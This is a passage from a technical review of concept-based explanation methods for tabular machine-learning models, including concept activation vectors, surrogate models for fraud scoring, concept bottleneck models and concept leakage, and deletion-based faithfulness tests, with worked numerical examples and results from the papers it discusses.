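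The choice of examples also mattered. On the census data, real rows gave similar results to artificial rows from a generator that imitated the correlations between columns. When Pendyala and Choi instead filled each column with random values, the classifiers' accuracy varied so much that their vectors were unreliable. On the synthetic table, where the columns are independent, random values worked almost as well as the original ones. Random values probably failed on the census data because filling in columns separately creates impossible rows, as it does for interventional Shapley values.

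Pendyala and Choi also propose the scores as a fairness test, and define a model as fair if it is equally sensitive to the concepts "female" and "male". They trained several networks on data with different gaps between the rates at which women and men were predicted to have high incomes. As the gap shrank, both scores moved towards zero. But in this table each concept is the negation of the other, so the same classifier serves for both with its direction reversed. The scores are therefore equal only if both are zero, and the second adds no information.

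### Concepts in health records

*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a harder problem. Its network used hourly intensive-care records with 70,770 columns to predict whether a patient would develop a kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Column scores were hard to use at this scale. Two standard scoring methods produced top-15 lists that shared little apart from two blood measurements doctors already use to judge kidney function, and the highest-ranked column on one list recorded the use of a warming blanket.

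Mincu and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Does the model encode the concept?** It does if the linear classifier separates the activations significantly better than it does after someone shuffles the labels.
- **Is the concept present in this patient?** This depends on how closely the patient's activations, or their recent changes, line up with the concept's vector.
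- **Does the concept influence the prediction?** The sensitivity measures this.

They checked the method on synthetic data in which one concept determined each outcome. The relevant concept clearly influenced its outcome, while sensitivity to the other concept stayed close to zero. They then tried four concepts on the real records.

| Concept | Could the classifier find it? | Influence on the prediction |
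|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury itself, as a check | Yes, with high accuracy | Clearly positive |
| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Yes, with 61–65% accuracy | Positive |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs), which can harm the kidneys | Yes, but less accurately than kidney injury | Small and unclear |
| Sex, which was not a column in the table | No | Not measurable |

The first result is only a check on the method, because the concept is nearly the same as the outcome. For antibiotics, the classifier was better than chance but wrong more than a third of the time, so its vector represents the concept only roughly.

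The painkiller test compared patients who took NSAIDs before a kidney injury with kidney-injury patients who hadn't taken them. Mincu and colleagues matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay and survival so that the classifier couldn't use these to tell them apart. The result may be weak because the model hardly uses information about painkillers, or because the vector doesn't capture it properly.

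A model can infer sex from other columns, so testing for it is sensible even when the table doesn't record it. The test found no significant vector for sex, but an auditor can't use such a result to clear a model because, as Mincu and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model ignores sex. The patients may have been too varied, or the differences may have appeared outside the hours examined.

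An analyst who expects to find a concept can also keep changing the examples, the layer and the time window until a significant result appears. As with groups of columns, the analyst should make these choices before looking at the scores.

### Encoding a concept and using it

A classifier that detects a concept in a hidden layer shows only that the layer contains that information. Networks often contain information that doesn't affect the prediction, as in the earlier example where the output didn't depend on the second activation.

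*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a tool for examining neural networks, stops at this stage. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner applied it to a version of the tabular foundation model TabPFN, using records from an emergency department. Their concepts were diagnosis codes at three levels of detail, such as "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock". For each of the network's 4,608 neurons (single activations, 192 in each of 24 layers), they calculated saliency and selectivity. Saliency measures how strongly the neuron's activation is associated with a diagnosis. Selectivity is that diagnosis's share of the neuron's total saliency across all the diagnoses considered.

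Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for any concept. In the model that predicted in-hospital death, one neuron in the first layer responded to a category of fluid and electrolyte disorders, but much less to dehydration and similar conditions. Another, in a late layer, responded to diseases of the circulatory system as a whole.

Selectivity depends on which concepts the analyst lists. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for shock and 0.1 for each of three other diagnoses, its selectivity for shock is 0.5. Removing two of the other diagnoses from the list raises it to 0.75, although the neuron hasn't changed. A network can also spread a concept over many neurons, so a low count of selective neurons doesn't show that it lacks the concepts. A concept activation vector can detect a concept spread this way, because it combines all the activations in a layer.

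Knauer and colleagues did not alter any neurons to see whether the prediction changed, so their results concern whether the model encodes a concept, not whether it uses it. They suggest altering activations in future work to reduce bias, which would also show whether the neurons they found affect the prediction.

Sensitivity comes closer to measuring use, but it can be positive for a concept that the model never reads. Suppose a lender's model uses income and has no column for home ownership. Homeowners tend to earn more, so a classifier that separates them from renters will probably find the direction for income, and moving along it raises the score. Conditional Shapley values also give credit to unused columns that are correlated with used ones. The result is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model can infer, but not to a developer looking for the input that caused a prediction.

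Sensitivity can also be close to zero for a concept that decided the prediction. It measures the effect of a tiny change, and a probability barely moves when the model is already confident. If a model uses the logistic function to convert a score into a probability $p$, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so the same concept appears about 25 times weaker. Mincu and colleagues saw this in their results and suggest using the method when a prediction crosses the threshold for an alert.

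### Explaining tree ensembles with a second model

Concept activation vectors don't work directly on tree ensembles, which have no hidden layer to examine. A tree ensemble's output also changes in steps, so its slope with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. This is a serious gap for tabular data. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier concept methods assumed a neural network, although boosted trees were still popular for tables. On the paper's data from an online retailer, boosted trees caught 68.3% of fraud at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 65.6% for the best neural network.

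The solution was to train a second model, called a surrogate, that uses concepts to imitate the original model's scores. The surrogate needs only the original model's inputs and outputs, so the original can be of any type. The six concepts were good customer history, high-speed ordering, suspicious delivery, suspicious device, suspicious email and suspicious items.

Fraud analysts labelled these concepts in 2,643 transactions. Bento and colleagues used most of those labels to train random forests, which then estimated the concepts for about 460,000 more transactions. The labels record the analysts' judgement, so there is no formula for which columns make an email suspicious.

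ConceptDistil has two parts. One predicts the probability $\hat c_i(x)$ that each concept is present. The other gives each concept a weight $\alpha_i(x)$, and the surrogate's score is the weighted sum:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\hat c_i(x)$$

ConceptDistil shows a user which concepts are present and how much each contributes to the score. Bento and colleagues measure fidelity as 1 minus the average gap between the surrogate's score and the original model's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. ConceptDistil's fidelity was 91.4% when it imitated boosted trees, compared with 93.3% for a surrogate without concepts.

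Part of that fidelity came from training both parts together, which lets the concept predictions become less accurate if this helps the surrogate match the original score. When Bento and colleagues trained the concept predictor first and then kept it fixed, its average AUC rose from 76.4% to 78.1%, but fidelity fell to 88.1%.

Even the lower figure doesn't show that the original model uses these concepts. The surrogate's score is a weighted average of the concept probabilities. It computes the weights from the raw columns, so they can differ for every transaction, and the score can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest concept probabilities. With two concepts at 0.1 and 0.9, for example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a score of 0.3. The surrogate could therefore match the original closely even if the concepts were meaningless.

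A good customer history should lower the suspicion of fraud, but because the weights in this formula are positive, its contribution can never be negative. If its probability is 0.9 and its weight is 0.2, the explanation shows it adding 0.18 to the fraud score.

### Adding causal links between concepts

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), from the same company, uses the same six concepts but connects them in a causal graph. An arrow from one concept to another means the first affects the second, and other arrows lead from concepts to the original model's score. Experts can draw the graph, or software can estimate it from data. To explain a transaction, DiConStruct sets one concept to present or absent, keeps its predictions for the other concepts fixed, and reports how much the predicted score changes. A concept can now lower the score, which solves the problem with good customer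 history. The user also sees the graph, with the strength of each arrow for that transaction.

DiConStruct has a global version, which uses the same weights for every transaction, and a local version, whose weights vary.

| Surrogate | Fidelity to boosted trees | Fidelity to a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts, from the ConceptDistil study | 93.3% | 98.4% |
| ConceptDistil, both parts trained together | 91.4% | 97.1% |
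| ConceptDistil, concepts trained first | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| DiConStruct, global | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| DiConStruct, local | 99% | 99% |

Moreira and colleagues explain that the local version reaches 99% because it receives the original model's score as an input. A surrogate given that score can reproduce it whatever the concepts mean. The global version's figures are more informative because it has to derive the score from the concepts.

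High fidelity also doesn't confirm the causal graph. In the appendix to *DiConStruct*, a graph with no arrows between concepts did about as well as the graphs that software had estimated. For boosted trees, the global version had a fidelity of 92.2% without those arrows and between 92.0% and 92.5% with them. A claim that one concept affected the score through another therefore needs separate evidence.

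The reported concept accuracy of about 82.5% is little better than the roughly 82% that always answering "absent" would achieve. According to the same appendix, the six concepts were each present in between 11% and 24% of the labelled transactions, or 18% on average. The AUC of 78% in the earlier study is better evidence that such models can recognise the concepts to some extent, since always giving the same answer would score 50%.

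A surrogate's fidelity should likewise be compared with that of a constant prediction on the same cases. If half of a model's scores are 0.1 and half are 0.3, a surrogate that always predicts 0.2 explains nothing about the model but has a fidelity of 90%.

### Concepts that clinicians define

CLEF, a method for medical data, keeps each concept's definition visible. *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) used it to explain a random forest that predicted the risk of death within ten years. The data covered 34,212 patients who had taken a treadmill test.

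A concept in CLEF is a list of conditions, and a patient has the concept if any condition on the list holds. Hypertension, for example, is present if the record contains the diagnosis or any of several blood pressure drugs. A clinician starts each list with one condition. The software then proposes others that would make the explanation more faithful and that resemble conditions the clinician has already accepted. The clinician approves or rejects each proposal.

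To explain the prediction for one patient, CLEF samples 1,000 other patients and gives more weight to those who resemble that patient. It then fits a small decision tree or a logistic regression that predicts the random forest's outputs from the concepts alone.

A decision tree on the concepts agreed with the random forest 88% of the time, and a logistic regression on the concepts agreed 87% of the time. A logistic regression on the raw columns agreed only 67% of the time. That gap is surprisingly large, because the raw columns contain all the information in the concepts. The concepts may help by including useful cut-offs, such as a body mass index (BMI) above 30, which a linear model can't represent using the raw columns. A small decision tree on the raw columns would have been a fairer comparison, since it can learn cut-offs.

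Elshawi and Al-Mallah also explained a model that used at most ten columns, so they knew which columns a correct explanation should name. CLEF's top three concepts included 93% of those columns on average. But naming extra columns doesn't lower this recall score, and some of the concepts are very broad. For example, "cardiometabolic" includes every condition listed under "obesity/diabetes" and "dyslipidemia" (unhealthy levels of fat in the blood).

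Because of this overlap, the concepts can't each change independently, a requirement that applies to columns too. A BMI above 30 is enough to make three of the five concepts true, including dyslipidemia, even in a patient whose blood fats are normal. In one CLEF explanation, a patient with hypertension, obesity and dyslipidemia would have been at low risk without the dyslipidemia. But under the clinician's definitions, anyone with a BMI above 30 has both the obesity and dyslipidemia concepts, so the explanation makes sense only for a patient who got the "obesity/diabetes" label because of diabetes.

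In these experiments, the software simulated the clinician's part in the interactive process by accepting every condition on a list that the second author had prepared. The results therefore show that CLEF can recover a known definition, but not that clinicians would agree on one.

### Changing a concept to see whether the prediction changes

An analyst can test an explicitly defined concept on the original model, without needing a hidden layer or a surrogate, by replacing the values in the concept's columns. If the concept captures what the model uses from those columns, the prediction should stay about the same when the new values keep the concept true and change when they make it false.

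Take the opposite-signs model and the row (1, −1), where the prediction is 1.

| Proposed concept | After changes that keep it true | After changes that make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The signs are opposite | Always 1 | Always 0 |
| $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is negative | Always 1 | 0 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but 1 for (−1, 1) |
| $x_1$ is positive | Always 1 | Always 0 |

The second concept is too narrow, because the model makes the same prediction for a combination outside it. The third seems to pass, but only because $x_2$ stays at −1. If the test starts from (1, 1) instead, making $x_1$ negative raises the prediction from 0 to 1. The analyst therefore has to repeat the test on many rows and check that the prediction changes in the same direction each time.

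On real data, the new values should come from actual rows whose other columns are similar to those of the case being tested. Otherwise, the test has the same problem with impossible rows.

The test cannot be run on a concept like "suspicious email" in the fraud data, because the analysts' labels show which transactions have the concept but not which entries to change to remove it.

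## Training a model that predicts through concepts

Developers can also build concepts into a model instead of looking for them after training. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the columns, then predicts the outcome from the concepts alone.

Suppose a lender's model has two concepts, unstable income and heavy debt. It gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, then calculates the risk of default:

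$$\text{risk} = 0.1 + 0.3 \times \text{unstable income} + 0.4 \times \text{heavy debt}$$

An applicant with an unstable income and no heavy debt has a predicted risk of 40%. A loan officer may know that the applicant's income looks unstable only because their permanent job has seasonal hours. The officer can set the "unstable income" concept to 0, and the predicted risk falls to 10% without retraining. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

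The idea has quickly become popular. Of the more than 100 papers on these models that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey in *What's in the Bottle?*, two appeared in 2020 and 50 in 2025. They point out that the design assumes the concepts capture everything in the input that matters for the outcome. If the lender's concepts leave out a recent job loss, the model either becomes less accurate or passes the missing information through the concept scores, where nobody expects it.

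How likely this is depends partly on the training. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three methods. In independent training, the part that predicts the outcome learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that the finished concept predictor produces. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

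$$\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $L_{\text{concepts}}$ and $L_{\text{outcome}}$ are the errors in predicting the concepts and the outcome, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count. If $\lambda$ is zero, the concept labels have no effect and the result is an ordinary network.

### Concepts from people and concepts from training

Most tables record the outcome but not the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) calls this scarcity of labels the biggest barrier to using concept bottleneck models, because a task with 20 concepts costs 20 times as much to label as a task with one. The ten datasets used most often in research on these models all consist of images or text.

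In tabular data, a concept with an explicit definition, such as hypertension in CLEF, doesn't need to be labelled or predicted. Training a concept predictor is worthwhile for concepts that depend on judgement, such as "suspicious email".

The alternative is to let the network discover its own concepts. This avoids the work of labelling, but the discovered concepts have no names. Someone has to look at which columns and cases each one involves and decide what to call it, and the name may not fit.

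*TabCBM* (Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network that learns a mask for each concept, which selects some of the columns, and computes the concept's score from them. The network can be trained with labels for all, some or none of the concepts. It matched or beat the leading methods on synthetic and real tables, and correcting its mispredicted concepts made its predictions more accurate. It also recovered known concepts from synthetic data, including data modelled on gene activity in single cells. This test is rarely possible on real tables, because their correct concepts are usually unknown.

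### Fraud concepts from old rules

Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues trained JOEL, a network from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, on an online retailer's payments (*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, 2020). JOEL predicts 12 labelled concepts, including all six that ConceptDistil later used, and feeds these predictions into a final layer that predicts fraud.

The dataset had 9.3 million payments, too many to label by hand, so Balayan and colleagues linked the retailer's existing fraud-detection rules to concepts. If a customer had tried several cards in the past week, for example, software labelled the payment "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Three fraud analysts also labelled 1,561 payments by hand. The researchers used 1,000 of these to retrain the network and the other 561 to test it.

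The table shows the AUC for some of the concepts. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Concept | Tested on labels from rules | Tested on analysts' labels | After retraining on analysts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

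JOEL had learned to reproduce the rules' labels, which often differed from the analysts'. For the concept "suspicious items", its ranking was closer to the reverse of the analysts' judgement than to the judgement itself. Retraining improved its performance on that concept but worsened it on four others, perhaps because the analysts disagreed about what the concepts meant. An analyst who sees high accuracy for a concept should therefore ask who or what produced the labels.

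Predicting through concepts doesn't seem to have harmed fraud detection. The chosen version of JOEL caught 22.8% of fraud at a false-alarm rate of 3%. Balayan and colleagues trained 71 networks that predicted fraud and concepts side by side, and the best caught 20.0%. They acknowledge that a network can output concepts without using their meaning to decide.

### Prototypical parts from medical records

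MEDIC discovers its concepts during training, in the form of the prototypical parts that the previous section described. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, built it to work in four steps:

1. Divide each numerical column into three ranges.
2. Apply a set of masks to the patient's record, each of which picks out a few columns and their ranges. The result of each mask is a part.
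3. Turn each part into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure its distance from the embeddings of stored prototypes.
4. Predict the outcome from a weighted sum of the distances, using the closest part for each prototype.

The network learns the ranges, masks and prototypes together. During training, a value near a boundary counts partly towards both ranges, so the boundary can shift gradually. MEDIC then fixes the boundaries and replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real patient's record. Some boundaries were close to the ones doctors use. For albumin, a blood protein, MEDIC's boundary was 3.7, while the usual lower limit is 3.5.

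Karolczak and Stefanowski measured performance by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is low if a model does badly on either sick or healthy patients. MEDIC scored 0.689 on liver disease and 0.737 on diabetes, while boosted trees scored 0.684 and 0.745. On kidney disease MEDIC scored a perfect 1.000, as did a random forest and an ordinary neural network. The datasets have only 312, 768 and 158 patients, so these small gaps don't show that any model is better.

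The explanations have a more serious problem. For one patient with liver disease, MEDIC listed the five most similar prototypes. This is the second, with a similarity of 0.846:

| Condition in the prototype | The patient | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| No enlarged liver | Enlarged liver | No |
| No spider-shaped blood vessels | None | Yes |
| Cholesterol of 667 or more | 370 | No |
| Copper of 103.76 or more | 42 | No |

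All five prototypes include "no enlarged liver", although this patient's liver is enlarged. Karolczak and Stefanowski also list the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the prediction. This can happen because MEDIC compares embeddings, and two parts that describe different conditions can have similar embeddings. A doctor who read the prototypes as a description of the patient would be misled. The list also leaves out the weights in step 4, so it doesn't show whether each prototype raised or lowered the predicted risk of death.

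### XNNTab and the features it learns

XNNTab (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) also discovers its concepts but is designed to name them automatically. It starts with an ordinary neural network, in which a single activation often responds to several unrelated patterns and is therefore hard to name. To address this, XNNTab adds a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a combination of learned features. The autoencoder is trained to keep most of these features close to zero for any given case, in the hope that each will stand for just one pattern.

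For the Adult dataset of US census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the last hidden layer has 32 activations and the autoencoder has 64 learned features. If $h$ stands for the activations, the calculation is

$$a = \text{ReLU}(Mh + b) \qquad\qquad \hat h = M^\top a \qquad\qquad \text{score} = W\hat h = (WM^\top)\,a$$

Here $a$ holds the values of the learned features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $M$ and $b$ are the autoencoder's parameters, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction of the activations, and $W$ holds the weights of the final layer. The last two steps are linear, so they combine into one set of weights, $WM^\top$. Each learned feature therefore has a fixed weight in the prediction, as an input column does in a linear model.

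To name a learned feature, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training cases that activate it most strongly. Software then searches for a short rule that covers as many of these cases as possible and no others. One rule for the Adult data is "age 20 or under and working 24 hours a week or less".

The table compares XNNTab with other models by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight. The last column shows the average number of learned features active per prediction.

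| Dataset | Columns | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Active learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 28.7 |
| Bank customers leaving | 11 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 33 |
| German credit | 21 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 58 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
| Gestures | 32 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
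| Forest cover | 54 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |
| Car ratings | 7 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 27 |

XNNTab beat both interpretable models on six of the seven datasets, although by only 0.008 on Adult. The comparison doesn't include an explainable boosting machine, which would have been a stronger interpretable baseline than a single tree.

Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab "fully interpretable", but they report that an average prediction on the Adult dataset uses about 29 learned features, almost twice the number of columns in the table. The rule for each feature has only about two conditions, but a reader would have to go through 29 rules to understand one prediction, which is more than they would have to read in a list of column scores.

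The rules also describe the learned features incompletely. The 15 rules that Elhadri and colleagues published for Adult each cover between 24% and 82% of the cases they are supposed to describe. The rule with the lowest coverage, "female, aged 18 or under and working 24 hours a week or less", covers 236 of the 978 people who strongly activate its learned feature. The other 742 are male, older or work longer hours, but their explanations would include the same rule.

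Many of the rules also overlap. An unmarried 30-year-old with an education level of 10 and no capital gains satisfies four of the 15 rules, and three of those four differ only slightly in their age and education limits. Seven others require a large capital gain. Several learned features therefore share the credit for being young and unmarried, just as correlated columns share credit in column scores. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that several rules are redundant and suggests pruning them.

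Even a perfect set of rules would leave out part of XNNTab's calculation. The model multiplies its weights by the values of the learned features, which can differ among people who satisfy the same rule. Learned features for which the software found no rule also affect the prediction. So although the weights are exact, the names given to the learned features are only approximate. An analyst could measure how much this matters by replacing each learned feature's value with 1 if its rule holds and 0 if it doesn't, then checking how much accuracy the model loses.

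### How information leaks through a concept

Even when people have chosen and labelled the concepts, the scores can carry other information. This is concept leakage. Suppose a lender's model has only one concept, heavy debt, and that applicants default only if they have heavy debt and have also just lost their job. Joint training could produce these scores:

| Heavy debt | Lost job | Score for heavy debt | Defaults |
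|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |

The concept appears to work perfectly, since every score is on the correct side of 0.5. The model also always correctly predicts a default when the score is above 0.9. But the difference between 0.7 and 0.95 encodes whether the applicant has lost a job, which the rest of the model can use, rather than anything about debt.

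A loan officer who sees a score of 0.7 will probably take it to mean that the debt is fairly certain. If the officer confirms the debt in the file and sets the score to 1, the prediction changes from repayment, which was correct, to default, even though the officer only confirmed what the score already indicated.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the four rows above are equally common, knowing whether an applicant has heavy debt provides 0.31 bits of information about default, while the model's score provides 0.81 bits, so 0.5 bits have leaked. Their concepts-task leakage score is based on this comparison, and their interconcept leakage score measures how much information about one concept leaks into another. Both leakage scores predicted well how models respond to corrections, and they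 outperformed earlier measures.

In one of their experiments, the outcome was positive if either of two concepts was present. When $\lambda$ was 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the outcome. When $\lambda$ was 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the outcome more closely than they followed the concept. Parisini and colleagues identify weak training on the concept labels as one of four main causes of leakage. The others are an incomplete set of concepts, concept representations that can hold too much information, and a final part of the model that is unsuited to the task.

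### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the design. Training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't stop it from containing other information about the input. A score could even encode the entire input and still meet the requirement.

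One test of this used images and left some properties out of the list of concepts. One classifier predicted a missing property from the true concepts, and another also had the model's internal concept scores. When the task was to identify an object's shape, the scores of a standard concept bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about a missing property that helped with the task. The equivalent figure was 35% for an ordinary network and 43% for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers. The standard model's scores also contained some information about a property that was irrelevant to the shape.

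The proposed remedy is a penalty that pulls each internal score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the loan example, this would push the 0.7 and the 0.95 towards the same value. At its strongest setting, the penalty removed all the measured leakage from the shape task, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Two other models that predict only from yes-or-no concepts reached 24.2%, so about a quarter is probably the highest accuracy those concepts allow. Most of the standard model's accuracy had come from information that its concepts didn't describe. On a dataset of bird species, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

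Parisini and colleagues partly answer this argument. They call a model "hard" if its two parts learn independently and it rounds every concept score to 0 or 1 before predicting the outcome. By their definition, such a model cannot leak, because its final part learns only from true concept values and never receives unrounded scores. Almudévar and colleagues accept that rounding creates a bottleneck, but they show that the layer before it still contains other information. So "never" is too strong for hard models, but it fairly describes models that pass on unrounded scores after joint training.

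Hard models are less accurate, and several newer designs try to avoid this loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that independent training reduced accuracy on news articles from 90.6% to 86.6%. Its own method, f-CBM, kept accuracy at 90.6% and had a concepts-task leakage score of 0.005, compared with more than 0.2 for two earlier methods. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also penalises excess information, and reports that accuracy stayed the same or improved. These results are consistent with Almudévar and colleagues, because removing leakage necessarily lowers accuracy only when the concepts leave out something the task needs.

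Other researchers accept some extra information and try to control it. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes hybrid models, which add unnamed scores to the named concepts. These scores improve accuracy but leave part of each prediction unexplained. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) proposes MixCEM for cases that differ from the training data, where leaked information can become misleading. The paper reports better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, with and without corrections.

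A developer who mainly wants experts to be able to correct concepts may not need a bottleneck. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to make such corrections in an ordinary trained network using a small set of labelled cases, and tests it on synthetic tables as well as images.

### What synthetic benchmarks reveal

Skirzyński and colleagues built datasets in which they knew both the concepts and the rule connecting them to the outcome. One task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary neural network was 88% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of concept bottleneck models before and after someone replaced every uncertain concept score with the correct value.

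| Source of the concepts | No corrections | All corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A list based on a limited sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with labels from an AI model | 71.9% | 53.6% |

With the right list of concepts, correcting the concepts made the model more accurate than the ordinary network. A list drawn from a limited sample was missing four of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of those four. Even with every concept on that list corrected, the model was 77% accurate on those robots, compared with 92% on the rest. With this list, neither the model nor any of three newer designs that pass extra information past the concepts beat the ordinary network.

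When an AI model supplied the concept labels, correcting the concept model's scores to their true values made its predictions much worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's original scores to 0 or 1 and fed them back in. Rounding changed none of the model's answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have relied on information in the decimals. Analysts can run the same test without concept labels on any concept model for tables.

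Corrections help less when some of them are wrong. A simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time. When the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, the accuracy of the model with the true rule's concepts rose from 84.5% to 88.6%, but when the expert corrected every uncertain concept, it rose only to 86.0%. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time helped much less than the expert, because its errors were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting.

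The benchmark can also generate the robots as tables, but these tables include each concept's true value. A model therefore doesn't have to recognise concepts from other columns, which is the step that went wrong in JOEL.

Concept models did best on a task made up of many separate checks. Skirzyński and colleagues asked models to decide whether completed Sudoku grids were valid and to pass uncertain cases to a person. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block was valid, and a grid is valid only if all of them are. With a required accuracy of 99%, the standard concept bottleneck model handled 80% of the grids by itself, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. They expect similar results for checking documents, where a valid form must also meet many conditions. But small errors add up when the answer depends on every concept. With blurrier images, accuracy on each concept fell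 by only a few percentage points, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half, and the model could handle only 59% of all grids by itself.

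## Checking an explanation against the model

In most tests of faithfulness, the analyst changes something that the explanation covers, then checks whether the model responds as the explanation implies. The unit changed can be a column, a group of columns or a concept. For example, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded a concept model's scores and its accuracy fell, which showed that the model relied on information in the decimals.

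### Deletion with and without retraining

A deletion test removes the units with the largest attributions from the model's input and measures how much the predictions change or how much accuracy the model loses. To delete a column, the analyst replaces its value with an average or with values from other rows. The columns of a group should all take their new values from the same row, as with permutation importance. To delete a concept, the analyst chooses new values that make its definition false. If the ranking is faithful, deleting the top few units should change the predictions or reduce accuracy more than deleting random units with the same number of columns.

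Testing an explanation by replacing feature values needs only the existing model, so it makes sense to run this test first. But the replacements can create impossible rows, as interventional attributions do. The test also favours attribution methods that fill in missing values the same way it does. Repeating it with values from another source, such as rows similar to the original, shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement values.

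The alternative is to delete the columns from the training data as well and train a new model. This avoids scoring impossible rows, but the new model isn't the one the analyst set out to explain.

The two versions can give very different results when columns share information. Suppose $x_1$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, $x_2$ is an exact copy of it, and the outcome is $2x_1$. The models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ both predict the outcome perfectly. The table shows the mean squared error after the analyst replaces the deleted columns with their average, 0, and after the analyst retrains without those columns.

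| Deleted | $x_1 + x_2$, not retrained | $2x_1$, not retrained | Either model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When two columns are near-copies, as in Au and colleagues' simulation, retraining lowers performance only if both are removed. Retraining also can't show which copy the original model used, but testing that model without retraining can.

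A faithful ranking can even score badly in a retraining test. Suppose we add an unrelated column $x_3$ with variance 1, and the outcome and the model are both $2x_1 + x_3$. The model relies most on $x_1$, then on $x_3$, and never uses $x_2$. Deleting $x_1$ and retraining leaves the error unchanged, but deleting $x_3$ raises it to 1. A ranking that wrongly put $x_3$ first would therefore score better after the first deletion. Treating $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a group fixes this, since deleting both raises the error to 4.

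### A student-performance model with overlapping columns

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) reports retraining tests on boosted trees that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. The data came from the tutoring platform ASSISTments. The 2012 dataset has 2.6 million answers by 18,022 students, and the 2009 dataset has 241,212 answers by 2,062 students. The 13 columns fall into five themes, including difficulty and the student's earlier accuracy. In the 2012 data, ten of the 78 pairs of columns have an absolute correlation of at least 0.4, and the highest is 0.92.

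Padi and colleagues ranked the columns by average TreeSHAP size, deleted the top ones, retrained the model and measured its AUC on students held out from both the training and the ranking. They did the same with rankings by permutation importance and by split gain, which is how much the trees improved by splitting on a column. They also deleted columns at random, ten times for each number of deletions. The table gives the results for 2012, where the AUC was 0.777 before any deletions. A lower AUC means that the deleted columns were harder for the model to do without.

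| Columns deleted | TreeSHAP | Permutation importance | Split gain | Random columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.647 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.688 |

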